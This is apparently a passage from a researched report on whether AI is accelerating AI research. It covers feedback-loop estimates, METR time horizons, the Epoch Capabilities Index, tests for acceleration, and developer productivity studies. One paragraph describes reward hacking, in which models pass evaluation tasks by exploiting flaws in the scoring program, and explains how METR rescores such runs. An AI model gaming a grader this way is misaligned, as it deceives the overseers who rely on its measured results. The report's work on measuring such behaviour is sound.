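| The uplift is 2.5x (Kwa's estimate), with Redwood's exponent | 0.20 |
| The whole 4x came from the latest 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
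| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues say themselves that the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and that research output rises by less than the productivity of staff. These corrections move the result well below the threshold. But an average over 16 points hides any recent strengthening, and the economists believe that the gain per point is increasing. The highest estimate of progress in methods, tenfold a year, also puts the loop above 1 by itself if research effort still only triples. (The calculation has a smaller flaw too: the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the score belongs to Opus 4.8.)

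The choice of r = 1 also comes from dividing one growth rate by another. *Estimating Idea Production* found that this method probably overestimates returns in chess substantially. In a METR note about the economics paper, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is more confident that no explosion is near. In a 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives 0.2 with Kwa's uplift and Redwood's exponent, so a fivefold shortfall is plausible. But the published calculation implies a much smaller shortfall, and the table shows that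 small changes are enough to eliminate it.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. The company's models completed tasks of about 15 minutes without human help 80% of the time, and they did no better in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. This is good evidence that AI is not about to do research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, since a researcher who has to correct an agent every 15 minutes may still get far more done than one with no agent.

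A multiple of 5 to 10 is also a poor guide to timing. If the loop doubled in strength every year, it would close the gap in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. By Amdahl's law, the gain from automating research comes late, when AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do. We should therefore expect a weak loop in 2026 whether r is 0.5 or 2, because φ is still low. Naam doubts that the loop would run away even after full automation, mainly because he expects diminishing returns to persist without a major conceptual breakthrough, and that is a claim about r.

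### Short spurts and growing budgets

A loop can pass the threshold and later drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe such growth spurts with a model in which training has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them. If each part uses half of the computing, even unlimited progress on one only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

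A METR experiment that they cite fits this account. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train fastest. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. For people, each 1% of speed-up cost about $2,500, and returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' diminishing returns were measured in a single run on one small model.

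Revenue has the opposite effect, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the next models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if this economic loop and the research loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning infinite growth within the model, in under six years. The simulation assumes that this automation has already happened, so it doesn't forecast when it will happen. Ord's point about generation time also applies to the simulation's infinite endpoint.

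The economic loop matters when inferring r from a company's results. The threshold of 1 applies to a company with a fixed stock of chips, which no frontier company has. Progress could therefore become self-sustaining through revenue while r stayed below 1.

### Why r is so uncertain

Estimating r requires records of research effort and software quality. The companies keep most of their data on research effort secret. Outsiders can estimate total headcount but not how many employees do research. They have little information on how much computing goes to experiments, and none on how much of the research budget goes to AI agents. The share of OpenAI's research compute used by its coding agents has increased 100-fold, which suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold rate in the calculation. If so, and if algorithms are still improving only threefold a year,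 the same method would give an r below 1.

Software quality is no easier to observe. Researchers infer it from the part of a model's performance that computing power cannot explain, and the amount of computing used to train models since 2024 is uncertain. Their estimates are usually averages over several years. If growth was steady, they can estimate the ratio of a to b from such an average, but not a and b separately, so they cannot tell how quickly a loop would speed up or slow down. They also cannot tell whether r has changed.

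The hardest problem is that research effort and computing power grew at the same time. If researchers found better algorithms mainly because larger computers let them try new things, their contribution looks larger in the historical data than it was. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Hans Gundlach and others, in which pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but by a factor of only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better algorithm is useless until the company has a bigger computer to run it on, and a software-only loop would stall.

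The economists also give a reason to doubt that extreme version. Companies may have found algorithms that suit huge computers because they knew they would soon have such computers. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past data cannot show how well that search would go, because no frontier company has had to try it.

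### Experiments on returns to research

An experiment could separate the effects of labour and compute on research progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company randomly assign its research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. If twice the labour with the same compute produced 1.3 times as much progress, the exponent on labour would be 0.38. A trial with human staff would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could begin immediately, but the answers would be guesses, because the managers have never been able to test them.

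A different trial would measure how strongly research effort responds to capability, which the economists call the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The company would randomly give some researchers an older model and others a newer one. With models one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain in research from a 15% gain, which is hopeless when research has no natural unit. The difference would be far easier to detect with models five points apart, where the gains to distinguish would be about 1.5x and 2.2x, but half the researchers would have to spend weeks using a model they knew was much worse.

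Trials of this length can measure a but not b, because b depends on how much harder the work becomes over several doublings. Retraining models with old and new methods at several sizes would provide some evidence by showing how much of past progress depended on scale. Outsiders can do this for small models, but only a few companies can afford it at the frontier. Contests such as the NanoGPT one could also help. The target there stays the same from year to year, so the rising effort needed for each further 1% improvement would give a direct estimate of b, but only for one small model and one narrow kind of research.

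## Scales of capability and why they disagree about acceleration

Capability has no unit like the metre, which can be added up to compare lengths. A test can show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but not whether that improvement is larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The size of each improvement depends on the scale used, so any claim that progress has sped up does too.

### How a change of scale creates acceleration

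Suppose a company releases five models a year apart, and their underlying ability rises by exactly one unit each time. Outsiders see only test results. On a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the pass rate follows a logistic curve, which climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The table shows two such benchmarks, along with a time horizon that doubles with each unit of ability. (A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.)

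| Ability | Pass rate at difficulty 2 | Pass rate at difficulty 4 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 2 hours |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 4 hours |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 8 hours |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 16 hours |

All the columns rank the models in the same order, but they differ on acceleration. On the easier benchmark, the yearly gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 percentage points, so progress seems to speed up and then slow down. On the harder one, they are 3, 7, 15 and 23 points, so progress speeds up throughout. The time horizon grows by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours. With the first year as the baseline, the rate ratio in the last year is 1x on the easier benchmark and about 8x on the harder one. For the time horizon, it is 8x when measured in hours and 1x when measured in doublings.

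Calculus shows where the extra acceleration comes from. If y is a score that changes over time and z = f(y) is the same score on another scale, then:

z″ = f′(y) × y″ + f″(y) × (y′)²

Here y′ is the rate and y″ is the acceleration. As long as f′ is positive, the models keep their order. When progress is steady, y″ is zero and the first term vanishes, but the second remains unless f is a straight line. A scale that bends upwards therefore turns steady progress into acceleration, and one that bends downwards turns it into a slowdown. Only a change of the form z = a + b × y, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves every ratio of rates.

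More test results would not settle which scale is right. Suppose someone replaces ability with φ = e^ability, so that the five models score 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55. The pass rate is then φ / (φ + e^difficulty), which predicts the same result as before for every model on every benchmark, even though progress now accelerates instead of being steady. People have to choose between the scales on some basis outside the test, such as how long the work takes a person or how much computing it takes to build the model.

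### How METR constructs the time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks can't track progress over a long period because models soon score close to 100%, and the harder test that replaces the old one has its own scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this. METR combined tests whose tasks range from one-second steps to problems that take experts a working day, and graded every task by how long a person needs to complete it.

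METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or has a researcher estimate the length if it has no usable time. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if β is 1 but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February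 2026, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter.

Because the method holds the tasks and the human times fixed, a doubling always means tasks that take a person twice as long, but each doubling isn't necessarily an equally large step for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it is. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

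Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale itself, because that is when models crossed its easy stretch. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. The scale can't explain all of the speed-up, though, since the horizon reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 after another nine months. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, entirely above the easy stretch.

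A model's horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the point where a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers, which produces the absurd number in the title. If people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same definition gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

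Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In its original paper, METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human testers were a small and biased sample, and concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real research tasks at OpenAI have grown far more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

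METR (2026) conceded many of these limits in a January note by one of the paper's main authors. Horizons in visual computer use, for example, are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. The author still defends the long-run slope, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length and a twofold error barely changes a slope measured over that range. This is a good defence of the seven-month average but a much weaker one for acceleration, which analysts have to detect in a short stretch at the end of the trend.

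### What METR's doubling times depend on

METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, called Time Horizon 1.1, and published the doubling time of the 50% horizon for three fitting windows:

| Models released | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first figure for the new suite reuses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

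On the new suite, the rate since 2024 is 2.2x the rate since 2019 but only 1.5x the rate since 2023. Both baselines include the faster period since 2024, which lowers the ratios. The post *METR Time Horizons* instead compares growth of about 3x a year before 2024 with about 10x a year afterwards, which is roughly a twofold increase in doublings per year.

Changing the suite alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mostly because the new mix of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so have a slightly different trend.

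Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. Tom Cunningham, now at METR, has pointed out that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. For instance, the published horizon doubled six times in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, or once every three months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half the published one, the horizon would have doubled only five times, or once every 3.6 months.

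As models approached the end of the suite, the statistical method began to matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. It had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow and stretched the horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) then tested how other reasonable choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6:

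| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the horizon is shorter even though performance is better. Opus 4.6 fails a few very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallower to fit those failures, which raises the estimate for long tasks. The drop with private tasks is almost entirely due to a few public machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

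These choices determine whether Opus 4.6 appears to show an acceleration. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. A rise from 5 to 12 hours implies a doubling every two months, while a rise from 5 to 7.2 hours implies one every 4.8 months. The second figure assumes that leaving out the public tasks barely changes the horizon of Opus 4.5, as was true of most models.

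In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At the 80% level, where the suite has more tasks of the relevant length, the same model was on the existing trend or slightly below it.

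A model's time horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. METR could count a reward-hacked run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and each rule gives a different horizon. If newer models cheat more often, the choice of rule also changes the trend across models.

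When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update has much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, doubling at a steady rate. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so the trend on checkable tasks may be weak evidence about the parts of research that AI has yet to take over.

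### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI makes no use of human time. Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the results of the models themselves, using item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of this kind:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

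Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of a question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, and in spring 2026 it combined 37 of them. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so GPT-4 and a 2026 model can be placed on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

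Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Other anchors would stretch or shift every score alike, so they would not change the ratio of two rates. That ratio does depend on the assumption that the logistic curve, rather than the φ version, describes ability in equal units. By a convention adopted only for convenience, each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

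The index also depends on its mix of tests. If companies concentrate on mathematics and coding, and many of the tests cover those subjects, the index will rise faster than general capability. Once a model gets nearly everything right, small differences in its remaining errors can change its score a lot. New, harder benchmarks fix this, but the trend then depends partly on which ones Epoch AI adds.

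### Effective compute and money as alternatives

Effective compute measures the gap in capability between two models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey of forecasters, defines it as the factor of extra compute that a team using the earlier model's algorithms would have needed to match the later model, with about three months to adapt. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown 4x.

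This scale has an advantage over the ECI because it only requires judging whether two models are equally good, not how far apart they are. The distance is measured in compute, which has a unit. METR could therefore define a threefold acceleration exactly for forecasters, as effective compute growing by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%.

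It is hard to decide when two models are equally good. Researchers have usually compared how well models predict text, which misses improvements from reinforcement learning. METR instead asked its forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging each model's economic value. The comparison is also hypothetical, since no company trains a model with 2020 methods on a 2026 budget. If the old methods could never match the new model at any size, the factor is undefined.

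The scales can be only roughly converted into one another. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 ECI points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, 15 points a year is 3.3 doublings of effective compute, or about 10x. *METR Time Horizons* also gives 10x a year for both effective compute and time horizons, but calls the match "a bit suspicious" and leans towards coincidence as the explanation.

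METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. In METR's trial on the NanoGPT contest, the estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Unlike a pass rate, this measure has no ceiling at 100%, but cheaper computing could raise it without any model becoming more capable.

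### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful public attempt to find out whether the trend has accelerated. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools.

For each measure, the researchers prepared the data in four ways, because the timing of releases can mimic acceleration:

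- only models that beat every earlier model, counted on their release dates
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record
- a daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, so that a company which splits the same progress into more releases does not seem to speed up

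They then fitted eight curves, in which t is time, y is the score and the other letters are constants:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | changes with the type of model |
| Piecewise linear | one line, with at most one bend | changes once or never |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c × ln t) | rises more and more slowly |
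| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a set date |

A flexible curve always fits past data well, so the researchers tested how well each curve predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve performed best.

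Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best overall fit came from separating reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, but that series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss an acceleration.

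The best-performing curve has two constant rates, so it describes a lasting speed-up rather than cumulative acceleration. But Epoch AI found that several curves with a continuously rising rate predicted individual measures about as well, so the study can't rule out compounding. The study also doesn't identify a single cause. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer at about the time reasoning models appeared. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

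Later ECI figures suggest that growth has held steady at its new, faster rate since the 2024 break, without accelerating further. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it found growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### One new model and several answers

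The spring 2026 debate over Claude Mythos Preview depended on similar choices. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives two readings. Outside estimates put the model at about 161 on the ECI, which was on trend. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months.

Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that both readings used the same Anthropic scores, which Naam had converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, the choice of comparison models can explain the difference, but the mix of tests can't. The AECI reading compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models, while the ECI reading compares it with the best models from any company. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so catching up alone could make its progress unusually fast by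 its own standards.

Todd also noted that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. The error changes where Mythos Preview falls relative to Epoch AI's trend line, but not the rate ratio within Anthropic's own series, because it affects all the scores alike.

Release timing matters more. Six months of progress in two months is a ratio of 3x, but if the period is counted until a full release a month later, as Todd suggests it might be, the ratio is 2x. Much also depends on the fitting window. Suppose a company releases models four months apart that score 100, 105, 110 and 115, a gain of 15 points a year. Two months after the last of these, it releases a model that scores 122.5, and six months after that, another that scores 125.

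| How an analyst measures the current rate | Points a year | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Between the 115 and 122.5 models | 45 | 3x |
| Straight line through the last three models up to 122.5 | 23.6 | 1.6x |
| Straight line through all five models up to 122.5 | 17.9 | 1.2x |
| Between the 115 and 125 models | 15 | 1x |

The fifth model arrived early, and the sixth returned the company to its earlier trend. Todd thought something like this could have happened with Mythos Preview. Its price was about five times higher, which suggested a much larger model, and a company that makes one unusually large increase in training compute gets progress sooner that it would have made later anyway. He thought this and chance were the most plausible explanations, and that AI's help to researchers was too small to account for the jump in capability.

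Statistical tests offer some protection against seeing a bend in every outlier. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion, which Epoch AI used for its piecewise curve:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of constants fitted. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two constants, the date and the change in slope. With the 11 record-setting models in METR's January data, a bend has to reduce RSS by about 35% to lower the BIC. One model far above the line at the end of the series could be enough to cause that reduction. The test is also too lenient if an analyst picks the most promising date from the chart and treats it as fixed in advance.

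The best way to tell a single step from a change in rate is to wait for more models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate around it, but says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. The Indian Express reports that, with those models included, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The baseline is still uncertain, however. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would also produce a ratio above 1.

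## Staff surveys, code counts and controlled experiments

Capability scores can show that models are improving faster, but not how much of the change comes from AI helping researchers. Measuring that requires studying people at work and estimating how much more productive AI makes them. Experimenters can randomly assign who uses AI, employers can ask staff for their own estimates, and analysts can count what people produce. So far, experiments have given the lowest figures and counts of lines of code the highest.

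### METR's trials with open-source developers

A randomised experiment gives the best evidence of cause, because chance decides who works with AI and who works without it. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 96 Google engineers did the same complex task. Those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide. But a single set task may suit AI better or worse than engineers' normal work does.

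*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that used real work. The 16 developers had contributed to the large software projects in the study for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because the developers chose the tasks first, writing longer code or splitting a job in two could not make AI look more useful. Across 246 tasks of about two hours each, AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

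The developers used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure is now out of date. The gap between what they believed and what was measured still matters, because it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. They worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reports a "speedup" of −18% for the returning developers and −4% for the new ones. The minus signs look like a slowdown but mean the opposite, because METR measures the change in completion time:

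S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time, and the uplift on those tasks is 1/(1 + S). Converted in this way, the results are:

| Developers | Change in time (confidence interval) | Uplift (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Returning, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
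| New, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both of the later intervals include 1x, so neither result establishes a gain. METR still thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with developers and calls the trial data unreliable.

The main problem is who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

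Suppose a developer has one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2, plus nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks to a trial, the measured uplift is 1.1x.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. But the 2.1x in the example would be too high if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. Agents also make the time spent on a task hard to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs.

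### What staff estimate

Surveys are cheap, and employers can use them for any kind of work. Their weakness is that respondents have to imagine how the past month would have gone without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, most of them academics, software engineers and researchers. The median respondent thought AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026. They estimated 1.3x for March 2025 in retrospect and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

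The survey asked about value separately from speed, and the median for speed was higher, at 3x. METR illustrates the difference with an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by the hours the same work would have taken by hand, the academic works 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters to the research. Redwood Research's "current work acceleration" has the same flaw of ignoring how much the work matters.

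METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI.
- It asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of the questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not.
- Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.
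- Seven people claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and it is confident that both were exaggerating.

The 1.3x for March 2025 is also doubtful. Developers in the first trial believed at the time that they were about 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84x. If people still overestimated by the same proportion, the 2x for March 2026 would be about 1.3x. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate this much, and 16 developers working on mature code are a weak basis for correcting a survey of other people with newer tools.

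Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff produced a higher figure, a median of about 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the estimate concerned projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude work they took on only because they had AI. It still thinks 4x is somewhat too high, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of how long their present tasks would take without AI, in which case their estimates would include that extra work.

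The figure first appeared in the system card, or safety report, for the model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research complained that the card did not give the question or say how long people had spent answering it. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic as much as making all its staff work 1.55 times as fast would. Anthropic later published more about its method, but neither number was measured.

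The same system card contains two reasons to be careful with staff impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution seemed real but was smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In a separate survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that even this count would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. A company might therefore learn more from longer interviews with fewer people than from a bigger poll. METR recommends asking managers and specialists in productivity, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

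### Counting code

Companies keep a record of every code change, so code counts don't depend on anyone's imagination. The simplest measure is the share of code that AI wrote. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

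The share of code written by AI does not measure how much the total has grown. If AI writes 80% of the code, the total has grown fivefold if people write as much as before, but not at all if AI only writes what people used to type. Daniotti and three co-authors (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to public code by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, which would have meant about 41% more code if people had kept writing as much as before. They estimated that AI had raised output by only 3.6%.

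Shares of AI-written code are also hard to compare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for colleagues to review) in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. The true share must be higher, because AI-written code often leaves no trace. The figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 80%, which counts lines instead of pull requests and covers a private codebase.

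It is more useful to count how much each person produces before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 802 developers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so a 90% AI share corresponded to about twice the output, not ten times.

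Some of that doubling had other causes. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. If everyone had responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, the subtraction would remove that effect. The main estimate is an uplift of 1.46x by April 2026. Only about 1.12x came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with use.

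The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Someone with a busy month may both submit more work and use more AI. Averaging over the whole period after adoption, He and colleagues got estimates from 1.14x to 1.42x, depending on the statistical method. They regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

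The study may also explain part of the disagreement with METR's first trial. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The developers in METR's trial worked on large, old projects, and many had little experience with the tools.

Faster coding doubled reviewers' workload. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

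### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what becomes of the extra code. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This is their estimate of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone:

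| What they counted | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3x |

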